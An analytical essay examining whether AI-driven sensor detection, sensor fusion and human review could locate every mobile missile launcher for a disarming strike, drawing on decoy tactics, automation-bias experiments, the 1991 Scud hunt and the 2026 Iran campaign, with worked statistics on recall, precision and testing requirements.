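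Decoys have drawbacks for the defender. They must move now and then, leave plausible tracks and have crews who appear to look after them, or a patient attacker will notice that they never do anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that once analysts have recognised a decoy, it also gives the attacker training examples. The defender can then change the design, and Geist expects AI to help with this kind of deception.

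Nets and roofs that hide a launcher can also slow its crew, which has to uncover the launcher before raising the missile. But a defender can hide most of its launchers while a few move, and rotate which ones move. Iran has reportedly used dummy launchers, so this kind of deception is not limited to great powers.

Retraining cannot teach a model to tell a perfect visual decoy from a real vehicle, so the attacker needs another kind of observation, such as a heat image, a radar image or a record of where the vehicle went the day before.

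## Can more sensors and human checks compensate?

An attacker can combine observations from different sensors or other sources into one judgment, which is called sensor fusion, or have people check what the software has found. Kallenborn counted on both remedies when he argued in War on the Rocks that AI does not work alone, and he expected drones with different sensors to raise fewer false alarms. Mathematically, both remedies reduce errors as long as the sensors and the people make different mistakes.

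### Two detectors instead of one

The original detector, with a recall of 95 per cent, has an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50 of the invented country's launchers (0.95⁵⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a recall of about 99.8 per cent (0.9^(1/50)).

Suppose this detector uses photographs, and the attacker adds an equally good radar detector. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so when one misses a launcher, the other is no more likely to miss it. If the attacker accepts an alarm from either detector, a launcher escapes only when both miss it, which happens to one launcher in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). If the attacker requires an alarm from both, a false alarm occurs only when both mistake an ordinary vehicle for a launcher, which happens to one vehicle in a million, but a launcher escapes if either detector misses it. The table adds a third detector of the same quality,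 perhaps one that uses heat.

| Rule for accepting an alarm | Recall | Chance of finding all 50 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 8% | 100 | 32% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 88% | 200 | 20% |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| At least two of three | 99.3% | 70% | 0.3 | 99.4% |

A majority vote among three independent detectors eliminates nearly all false alarms and still leaves a good chance of finding every launcher, which is more than any realistic improvement to a single detector would achieve.

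Software can also calculate the probability that a vehicle is a launcher instead of counting the detectors' votes. Before any detector is used, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 2,000. An alarm multiplies these odds by 950, because a launcher is 950 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to set off the detector (0.95 / 0.001). The odds become 950 to 2,000, a probability of 32 per cent. A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 950 again, to about 450 to 1. If the second detector does not go off, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. With two detectors, about 205 vehicles set off only one of them, and an attacker who wants to destroy every launcher can't ignore these vehicles, because on average nearly five of them are launchers.

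### Cover that defeats both sensors

Different sensors fail for different reasons. Cloud blocks a camera but not a radar, and a launcher with a cold engine still reflects radar waves. But some cover blocks every overhead sensor. A launcher in a tunnel, under a motorway bridge or in a barn with a metal roof appears in neither photographs nor radar images.

If each launcher has a 2 per cent chance of being under such cover when the attacker looks, and the two detectors work as before on the rest, their combined recall falls from 99.75 to 97.8 per cent (0.98 × 0.9975). The chance of finding all 50 launchers falls from 88 to 32 per cent.

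| Chance that a launcher is under shared cover | Chance that two detectors find all 50 | Upper limit with any number of such detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 90% |
| 1% | 53% | 61% |
| 2% | 32% | 36% |
| 5% | 7% | 8% |

Adding more detectors that fail under the same cover barely helps. If each of 50 launchers has an independent 2 per cent chance of being under that cover, even a hundred such detectors could not raise the chance of finding all 50 above 36 per cent. The defender can also reduce the chance of finding them all from above to zero by always keeping one launcher in a tunnel.

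The same cover hardly matters for damage limitation, where the attacker hopes to destroy most of the force. The two detectors would miss about one launcher on average instead of practically none.

False alarms from different sensors can also share a cause. If ten heavy cranes look like launchers in both photographs and radar images, requiring an alarm from both sensors leaves about ten false alarms instead of 0.1, and precision falls from 99.8 to 82 per cent. An adversary could create the same problem deliberately with decoys that reproduce a launcher's shape, heat and radar echo.

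Two detectors may also have the same gaps in their training labels. Vehicles are hard to recognise in radar images, so analysts may use a photograph of the same place to help label them. Any launcher they overlook in the photograph is then missing from both sets of labels.

Agreement between sensors can be falsely reassuring when some launchers are hidden from all of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. An attacker with two detectors could estimate the number of launchers similarly, by multiplying the numbers that each detector found and dividing by the number that both found. Suppose ten of the 50 launchers are in tunnels, where neither detector can find them. Each detector finds about 38 of the other 40, and about 36 launchers are found by both. The estimate is 38 × 38 / 36 ≈ 40, so the attacker would conclude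 that it had found practically all the launchers, even though it had missed the ten in tunnels.

The dispute over sensor fusion is mostly about whether the same cause can make several sensors fail at once. Kallenborn is right that another sensor can supply what a photograph lacks, which weakens Loss and Johnson's claim that nothing can make up for poor data. But the defender will look for cover that works against every sensor it knows about. Published detection experiments give little idea of how often it would succeed, because most test one sensor at a time on targets in the open. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of launchers escape both sensors in a pair, an attacker would have to hide about 1,500 test launchers as skilfully as the opponent would, and find every one.

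A source that doesn't depend on images, such as intercepted radio traffic or an informant in the missile brigade, would be more useful than another camera because it might reveal a launcher inside a tunnel. But an attacker can't acquire many such sources on demand.

### The launcher moves while the attacker checks

Even a complete list of launchers shows only where they were when the sensors detected them. Horowitz and colleagues argue that second-strike forces survive in large part because launchers and submarines are hard to find and track for long enough to deliver a weapon. They accept that machine learning could help, but warn that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

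The weapons can also fail. If two independent detectors find each launcher 99.75 per cent of the time and one munition destroys a located launcher 90 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. Firing three munitions at each launcher would raise that chance to 84 per cent if they fail independently. But the attacker can't tell the launchers from the false alarms, so it would have to fire three at each of the 250 alarms, or about 750 in total. If a launcher has driven away, all three munitions aimed at its old position will miss.

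Launchers don't have to move often for this to matter. Suppose each one changes its hiding place once a day on average, at random times, and the weapons take 30 minutes to arrive. A given launcher has a 98 per cent chance of staying put for those 30 minutes, but the chance that all 50 do is only 35 per cent (e^(−50 × 30/1,440)). If 25 analysts first spend a minute on each of the 250 alarms, the check adds ten minutes and the chance falls to 25 per cent. In a crisis, the launchers might move every four hours on average, which would reduce the chance that they all stay put during the flight alone to about 0.2 per cent.

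These figures are for weapons aimed at fixed points. A munition with its own sensor could search the surrounding area when it arrived. If it could search two kilometres in every direction, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would need three minutes to get out of range. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers only 40 kilometres in that time, so the attacker would have to fire from within that distance.

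Otherwise the attacker would need to follow every suspect vehicle until the weapons arrived. At one drone per alarm, about 250 drones would have to survive over hostile territory at once. Following only the vehicles flagged by both detectors would reduce that number to about 45, but would leave about five launchers untracked. Human checks could also reduce the number of alarms, if the drones could keep watching while the analysts worked. The weapons also have to land almost together, so the launcher that analysts confirm first has the most time to move before the strike.

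### Reviewers reject real targets too

Human review has much the same effect as requiring a second alarm. Analysts cannot examine all 100,000 vehicles, so they look only at those the software has flagged. They can reject false alarms, but they may also wrongly reject launchers, and they cannot recover a launcher the software missed.

Suppose analysts check the 250 alarms from the two independent detectors. They reject 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the launchers, an error rate that would be excellent by ordinary standards. The false alarms fall from 200 to 20, and precision rises from 20 to 71 per cent. But the chance that all 50 launchers remain on the list falls from 88 to 32 per cent, as it did when 2 per cent of them were under cover.

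*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a simulation that assumes analysts recognise 90 per cent of real attacks. When they could review only 12 per cent of the software's alerts, the combined system caught 97.1 per cent of attacks and acted on 12.6 per cent of harmless events. Reviewing every alert cut these false alarms to 0.7 per cent but also reduced detection to 88.5 per cent. This result follows from the assumption about the analysts, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how well real people perform.

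In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had 801 untrained volunteers check twelve pairs of faces each on an iPad. Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't know what the software had concluded. They accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the software's loosest setting, and 21 per cent of those from a setting that allowed about a hundredth as many.

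The false matches that get through a strict setting are the pairs that look most alike, to people as well as to the software. Launcher detectors would probably have the same problem, because once engineers had eliminated the easy mistakes, the remaining false alarms would tend to be lorries that an analyst might also mistake for launchers. A stricter setting is still worthwhile. If the volunteers' error rates applied to all the software's false matches, cutting those matches a hundredfold would still cut the number left after review about fortyfold.

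The volunteers accepted only 67 per cent of correct matches, with "I am not sure" counted as a rejection, and this is a bigger problem for a disarming strike. Edakoth and colleagues note that the large share of mismatches may have made people too ready to answer "different", and they expect trained examiners to be better at catching false matches. But analysts checking launcher alarms at 20 per cent precision would also see mostly false ones, and might become too ready to reject real ones.

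Four algorithms had similar accuracy, but one algorithm's false matches fooled people nearly twice as often as another's. An agency that tested its detector and its analysts separately would miss this, because the number of errors that get past both depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Human review can improve precision. In the US military test described earlier, analysts who used the software's cues reached more than 95 per cent precision, higher than either the analysts or the software alone. But that figure does not count the targets that both missed, and those would decide whether a disarming strike succeeded.

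### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A reviewer who sees the software's conclusion may no longer judge independently. In a search for launchers, automation bias, the excessive reliance in the first of Horowitz's three stages, would lead reviewers to accept false alarms. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it, would lead them to dismiss real launchers.

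The most alarming result comes from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

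In a laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, 135 participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before the robot's advice and 54 per cent after it disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed 67 per cent of such answers, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told them that it could be wrong. None of them took part as trained operators, and the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real target identification.

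Future army officers did much better in a different task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then made a suggestion, and participants could change their answer.

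On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong raises the estimates to about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets had also answered 77 per cent correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for civilians, and knew more about AI. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they cannot show that military training caused it.

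Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the study seems to have counted anyone who kept the same answer after correct advice as rejecting it. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, and cadets would have received any AI advice in only 524 of the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch.

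Much of the difference between the two experiments may arise because the cadets could compare the easier aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Those who felt less certain were more likely to defer to the robot. An analyst with a clear photograph of a launcher can check it as the cadets did, but one looking at a grey smudge under trees has little to check against, like Holbrook's participants. The software is also least reliable on such unclear images.

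Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Basing trust on testing is sensible, as long as the tests resembled field conditions.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

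Long experience with a detector could still make analysts worse at catching its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people worked with a biased AI system and kept making its errors after they stopped having its help. In one experiment, they made those errors no less often than before. Analysts who had worked for a year with a detector that missed launchers under nets might learn to miss them too.

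### Seconds to decide

Checking takes time, and a hurried check may be much less useful. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a study funded by the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Seventeen people on a virtual-reality drone flight over a dim landscape had two and a half seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or not. A coloured marker showed them an AI assistant's classification. In some blocks the marker appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. In others it appeared about a second later and was right 90 per cent of the time.

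| Situation | Accuracy with the instant assistant | Accuracy with the delayed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, AI right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Individuals, AI wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Simulated teams of eight, AI wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

The team members never met. Baker and colleagues combined their recorded answers by computer, weighted by response time. They attribute the gap between the teams to the instant marker, which led people into the same mistake, so adding more people did not cancel it out. People shown the delayed marker had already begun to form their own view when it appeared. Adding readings of the participants' brain activity raised the teams with the instant assistant to only 82 per cent.

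The figures for individuals are better evidence than those for teams. If eight independent people are each right 61 per cent of the time, a simple majority vote is right only about 73 per cent of the time, so the teams probably reached 100 per cent largely because of the weighting. The delayed assistant would have been wrong on only about 15 of the 150 objects each person saw. Because it was both slower and more accurate, the experiment can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of a better reputation. Even so, the results give reason not to count eight analysts who see the same marker as eight independent checks.

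Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology images with AI advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they gave it an average weight of 0.48 with ample time and 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people made their own decision first and then accepted AI advice more readily when they had more time.

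Both results make sense if hurried people stick with the first answer they have, whether it was the machine's suggestion or their own guess. An agency could therefore protect its analysts' independence by asking for their judgement before showing them the software's, but this takes more time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites an experiment under time pressure in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster and about as accurately.

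Hiding the software's output from analysts would also be difficult in a launcher search, because they know that every image in the queue triggered an alarm. The agency could mix in images that did not trigger one, but the analysts would then have more to check while the launchers moved.

### Advisers in an imaginary crisis

The last people to check a disarming strike would be a head of government and a few advisers. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, sponsored by the US State Department, in which players acted as the advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. Over successive rounds, AI took on more of the work of nuclear command, first merging data, then supporting decisions, and finally targeting.

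The players trusted human advice more than machine advice, although the exercise did not measure how much more. They asked how accurate the systems were, how they had been tested and whether an opponent had poisoned the data. They worried most about poisoning when they had to rely on a single system that merged many streams of data. Merging can itself create a shared cause of failure, since a fault or an intruder in that system affects everything that reaches the leader. Some players were willing to leave the systems running in a crisis to see how well they performed, but not to act on the results.

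This is some evidence that leaders won't trust AI too readily. But the players included AI researchers, who asked many of the awkward questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. The policy specialists distrusted systems that were hard to understand, whether or not those systems were technically realistic. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2023, as the US military has come to rely on Maven in a real war.

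Preferring human judgement is not always safer either. Several players warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

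One technical expert in the exercise pointed out that the same algorithm can be reasonable or dangerous depending on how people use its output. Advisers who treat an alarm as a lead look for other evidence, but those who already suspect that a launcher is in a certain valley may take the alarm as confirmation and stop looking. Holbrook's participants became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although it agreed at random.

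## What real hunts for mobile missiles have shown

Air forces have hunted mobile missiles in several wars, using many kinds of sensors and having people check what the sensors found. The two most useful cases are Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026. None of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead, and the attackers used only conventional weapons. In both wars the attackers had weeks to search and far better aircraft than the defender, but they could not determine how many launchers they had destroyed.

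### Eighty claims in Iraq

Iraq began firing Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel on 18 January 1991. The United States and its allies diverted a large part of their air power to searching for the launchers, partly to keep Israel out of the war. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official study of the campaign, counted roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles in 43 days. Its summary report, quoted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page, records that aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers and special forces about 20 more.

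Iraq probably never had that many mobile launchers. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a pseudonymous but footnoted 2026 essay by secretaryrofdefenserock, reports that postwar analysts put the total at roughly 36, so the claims came to nearly three times the whole force.

The Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. It concluded that most, and possibly all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker lorries or other things that resembled launchers. The lorries' heat and radar signatures were "impossible to distinguish" from those of launchers and their support vehicles. If so, better training would not have helped a detector using the same sensors. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), now in the National Security Archive, adds that Iraq tended to operate its launchers in areas with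 many other vehicles.

Although no kill was confirmed, a few real hits could have gone unrecorded. Iraq could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher, according to the same study. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any launchers, but a UN spokesman told Time that the inspectors had supervised the destruction of only some of the surviving ones, and that Iraq claimed to have scrapped the rest itself. Even if four of the aircrews' 80 claims were correct, their precision was only 5 per cent.

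Pilots saw 42 Scud launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases. More than 80 per cent of the launches took place at night, and the launcher usually reached a hiding place before an aircraft could identify it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, a launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, leaving 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) to search.

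A flight test before the war had predicted this. Secretaryrofdefenserock reports that the types of aircraft later used in the hunt had less than a 50 per cent chance of finding a launcher even when their crews had its precise coordinates. When the missile was not upright, finding the launcher was "virtually impossible". A disarming strike must come before any missile is raised, so the aircraft would have to find every launcher with its missile still lowered and no launch to guide them.

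The coalition did much better against fixed sites. It destroyed or neutralised 64 launch positions in western Iraq within days, but Iraq never tried to fire from them. Similarly, in the Second World War, Allied bombers attacked 96 large German launch sites for the V-1 flying bomb, and the Germans used at most two of them. They switched to small, camouflaged sites, and bombing these had little effect on the number of launches.

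### Why 1991 may be a poor guide

Long and Green think analysts have drawn the wrong lesson from the Scud hunt. They give five reasons why it says little about an American attack on nuclear missiles:

- American intelligence had not studied the Scud force for long and had not identified its main launch sites and hiding places before the war.
- Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept.
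- The coalition used fighter-bombers with conventional weapons, which need a much more precise location than fast nuclear missiles do.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, so it is easier to move and harder to detect.
- Scuds were inaccurate and could not reach the United States, so the coalition took few risks to destroy them.

The reason about nuclear weapons does not apply to a conventional attacker, who would face the same problem as the pilots of 1991. The reason about communications depends on how the defender chooses to communicate. Long and Green argue that a nuclear state would not want to rely on couriers, because its crews would be isolated and slow to retaliate, and might need authority to fire on their own. They may be right about most states in peacetime, but a state that expects the enemy to intercept its radio traffic could decide to accept those drawbacks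 in a crisis.

Long and Green's point about preparation is stronger. American commanders knew roughly how Iraq would hide its Scuds, but considered the missiles militarily unimportant and made no plan to search for the mobile ones. Long and Green contrast this with Lebanon in 2006, where the Israeli air force destroyed most of Hizballah's longest-range rockets on the first day of the war. The rockets that survived were mostly much smaller than Scuds.

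The United States prepared far more thoroughly before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Loss describes how fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands worked together to identify likely launch areas. Iraq fired no Scuds, so this preparation was never tested against them. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq still had any.

Long and Green also point to equipment that did not exist in 1991. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, can watch an area from high altitude, reportedly with video and radio sensors. A system called Real Time Regional Gateway combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a transmitter quickly. Ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks can detect passing vehicles, and someone with access to a launcher might hide a tracking device on it.

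They wrote in 2015 that the United States could potentially use such drones to track mobile missiles in real time in countries with limited air defences, and named Iran, where an RQ-170 had crashed in 2011, as an example. The 2026 war was therefore a fairer test of their argument than the Scud hunt, although the weapons were again conventional.

### The launcher counts in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the campaign continued until a ceasefire in April. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of an estimated 470 ballistic-missile launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. On 19 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said ballistic-missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. President Trump said on 1 April that very few of Iran's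 launchers were left.

Two days later, CNN published a much higher estimate of what had survived. Three people familiar with the intelligence said that roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong".

The estimates rose further after the ceasefire. On 7 May the Washington Post reported a CIA assessment that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. On 12 May the New York Times reported about 70 per cent (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the latest estimate on 14 November. It covers missiles rather than launchers, and the Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*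 gives the range as 1,500 to 2,500.

| Date in 2026 | Whose figure | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | Launchers destroyed or disabled, out of about 470 | About 60% |
| 19 March | Hegseth | Fall in ballistic-missile attacks on US forces | 90% |
| 3 April | US intelligence, reported by CNN | Launchers intact, possibly including buried ones | About 50% |
| 3 April | Israeli military officials, reported by CNN | Launchers still operational, leaving out buried ones | 20–25% |
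| 7 May | CIA, reported by the Washington Post | Mobile launchers retained | About 75% |
| 12 May | US intelligence, reported by the New York Times | Mobile launchers retained | About 70% |
| 14 November | US officials, reported by the Wall Street Journal | Missiles held | 1,500–2,500 |

Unnamed officials leaked all the intelligence figures, and they may have had reasons to give a high or a low number. But several news organisations obtained similar figures, and the American and Israeli counts for early April conflict less than they appear to.

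### Buried launchers and dummy ones

The two counts differ mainly in what they include. Britzky and colleagues explain that Israel left out launchers that strikes had buried or trapped in caves and tunnels, while the American total may have included them. If both counts started from 470 launchers, the American half would be 235 and the Israeli 20–25 per cent would be 94 to 118. The gap of about 120 to 140 would be launchers that were out of reach underground but not destroyed.

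Whether such a launcher counts as a success depends on how soon Iran can dig it out. According to QOSHE's *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*, which summarises a New York Times report of 3 April, Iranian crews were putting some bunkers and silos back into use within hours of a strike. By May, American intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile storage and launch sites.

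The same New York Times report said that Washington could not be sure how many launchers it had destroyed, because Iran had put out decoys. As in 1991, video of an explosion could not show whether the target had been real.

This may help explain why the estimate of surviving launchers rose from about half in April to 70 or 75 per cent in May. Analysts may have learned that some launchers they had counted as destroyed were decoys. Iran may also have repaired damaged launchers, or recovered buried ones that the April estimate did not include. The public reports do not show how much each factor contributed, and the two estimates may not have covered the same kinds of launcher.

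The missile figures are even harder to reconcile. An Israeli estimate put Iran's stock at close to 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. Official reports from Israel and the Gulf countries suggest that Iran had fired at least 1,850 by mid-April, according to *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, a Bloomberg article in The Spokesman-Review. Even if the bombing had destroyed none, Iran should have had no more than about 650 left, or 26 per cent. Yet according to the May assessments, it still had about 70 per cent of its stock.

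Iran would have needed more than 6,000 missiles at the start for 1,850 to be only 30 per cent of the stock. Rapid wartime production and different definitions could each explain part of the gap. The May figure, for instance, included cruise missiles, and the Israeli estimate may have left out some short-range missiles. But an error in the prewar count is at least as likely. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence", even with all the classified information.

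The November range also includes missiles Iran built after the bombing. Bloomberg reported an intelligence estimate that Iran could make about 50 a month, or 350 in the seven months after the ceasefire. Even so, the low and high estimates differed by 1,000 missiles, after a war in which American and Israeli intelligence had focused on few things as closely. Kallenborn's idea of waiting until every launcher is located would require a far better count.

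### Fewer launches are not fewer launchers

The Pentagon's 90 per cent figure and the intelligence estimate of 50 per cent can both be right. If Iran had half its launchers left and fired a tenth as many missiles, each remaining launcher fired a fifth as often as before. By the Israeli count of operational launchers, each fired a little under half as often as before.

The Scud hunt had produced the same pattern. According to an Air Force account released by the US Department of Defense (1996), Iraq fired an average of five Scuds a day in the first ten days and one a day over the remaining 33. Launches therefore fell by about 80 per cent, although no launcher kills from the air were confirmed. According to secretaryrofdefenserock, the Survey attributed the decline to disruption. Aircraft threatened the crews and attacked the routes between the missile stores and the launch areas. Launches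 increased again in the last two weeks of the war, and on 25 February a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

Iran also had its own reasons to fire less. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* reports that American officials believed Iran was hiding many launchers to keep some leverage if the war continued or to pose a threat after it ended. Iran was still firing about 20 missiles a day.

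Suppressing launches is valuable in a conventional war because a missile that stays in its tunnel does not hit a base or a city that day. It could also help an attacker limit the damage from a nuclear force, by giving it more time to find the launchers and leaving its missile defences fewer missiles to intercept at once. But a hidden nuclear launcher still deters as long as it can come out later and fire, because even a reduced rate of nuclear launches, such as twenty a day in the fifth week of a war, would be a catastrophe.

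### What saved the launchers

Much of Iran's force survived for reasons unrelated to how well the attackers could recognise a launcher in an image. Two of CNN's sources named the tunnels and caves that Iran had spent decades building as a primary reason the strikes had not done more damage. The attackers knew where many of the entrances were and bombed them, along with the bulldozers that Iran used to clear the rubble.

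A shortage of weapons limited what commanders could do next, and even a perfect detector could not have changed that. The United States had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China. The New York Times reported that commanders therefore chose to seal many entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites with the missiles inside.

A conventional attacker may be unable to destroy mobile launchers in a garrison under a mountain, even if it knows exactly where they are. It might trap them for a time by sealing every exit, but it would have to seal the exits almost simultaneously and then keep them closed. This complicates Pimpale's argument that a surprise attack could catch most mobile launchers in their garrisons, whose locations are known.

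Launchers outside the tunnels posed the more familiar problem of tracking moving targets. Two of CNN's sources said that Iranian crews had managed to fire and then move away, which made them difficult to track. Bloomberg reported that Iran had dispersed its launchers across the country and kept moving them between sites. In March the investigative group Bellingcat documented an American effort to mine the roads leading out of suspected missile bases, as secretaryrofdefenserock notes. A mine can stop a launcher that no one has tracked, provided the crew has to use that road.

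Nobody outside the governments involved knows how much effort went into hunting launchers. By 6 April the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets, but these included ships, command centres and factories. Secretaryrofdefenserock gives two possible explanations for the high survival rate. Either the attackers devoted little of their firepower to mobile launchers, or they devoted a great deal and failed, as the coalition had in 1991. Secretaryrofdefenserock leans towards the second, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

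### What is known of AI's part

American targeting staff very probably used Maven in the campaign, since Reuters mentioned it alongside the strikes on Iran, but that does not show whether Maven found any mobile launchers. The CNN, New York Times and Bloomberg accounts of what Iran had left do not mention AI or describe munitions that searched for launchers and attacked them without a human decision.

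The share of launchers found does not alone show how well a detector worked, because it also depends on how many launchers were in the open. If half of a country's launchers are in tunnels and a detector recognises 95 per cent of the others, it finds 47.5 per cent of the force. A detector that recognised only 47.5 per cent of launchers would find the same share if the whole force were in the open.

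An analyst would need records from both sides to calculate recall and precision, and to see how often a correct alarm came too late. The United States and Israel know which vehicles their software marked, when it marked them and whether a weapon was close enough to strike. Iran knows where its launchers and decoys were at the time. Hegseth told Iran's leaders on 16 April that the United States knew what military assets they were moving and where. He gave no evidence, and he had an obvious reason to make the claim even if it was false.

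### How far Iran resembles a disarming strike

The Iranian campaign was in some ways harder than a surprise attack on a nuclear force might be. Iran had fought Israel and the United States in June 2025 and prepared for another war by dispersing its equipment and giving provincial commanders more authority. The attackers had many other targets and were saving some of their best weapons. If they had believed the launchers carried nuclear missiles aimed at their cities, they would probably have used those weapons and accepted heavier losses.

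Other features made the hunt easier. The attackers had more than five weeks and could return to a site as often as they had aircraft available. Each launch revealed the launcher's position. Iran's air defences were also much weaker than Russia's or China's. However, secretaryrofdefenserock thinks they were still dangerous to slow surveillance drones, and doubts that the United States had nearly enough of these drones to watch such large, mountainous areas.

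How successful the outcome looks depends on the attacker's goal. In 1985 the United States aimed to destroy at least 50–75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles. If buried launchers count as losses, the Israeli figures for early April put 75–80 per cent of Iran's launchers out of action, which would meet that goal. The American estimate from the same week would only just meet it, and the May estimates of 25–30 per cent losses would fall well short. None of these figures is close to what a disarming strike requires.

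They also measure what the attackers achieved over weeks, whereas a strike on nuclear forces would have to succeed before the crews could fire. The most relevant figure would be the share of launchers that the United States and Israel destroyed in the first hours of 28 February, when they had the best chance of surprise. Neither government has published that figure, and because of the decoys, they may not know it themselves.

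## What relying on such a weapon would require

Months after the bombing of Iran, American officials could say only that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. A government considering a disarming strike would need a much firmer count of the launchers, as well as evidence from tests that its weapons could find them all. Tests can justify relying on a detector for some purposes, but almost certainly not for a disarming strike.

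### 1,400 trials without a miss

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 50 of the invented country's launchers, a detector needs a recall of about 99.8 per cent, which allows one miss in about 475 launchers. Testers can hide a launcher and see whether the detector finds it. One success is weak evidence, since a detector that missed half of all launchers would pass this test half the time.

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is *q*. If the trials are independent, the chance that it finds all *n* test launchers is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence work out the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

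(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so:

*q* ≈ 3 / *n*

Testers need about 1,400 trials without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.21 per cent, according to the statistical rule of three (3 / 0.0021). At one trial a day, that takes almost four years.

Each miss makes the test longer.

| Misses during the test | Trials needed to show 99.8% recall with 95% confidence |
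|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,400 |
| 1 | about 2,250 |
| 2 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | about 5,000 |

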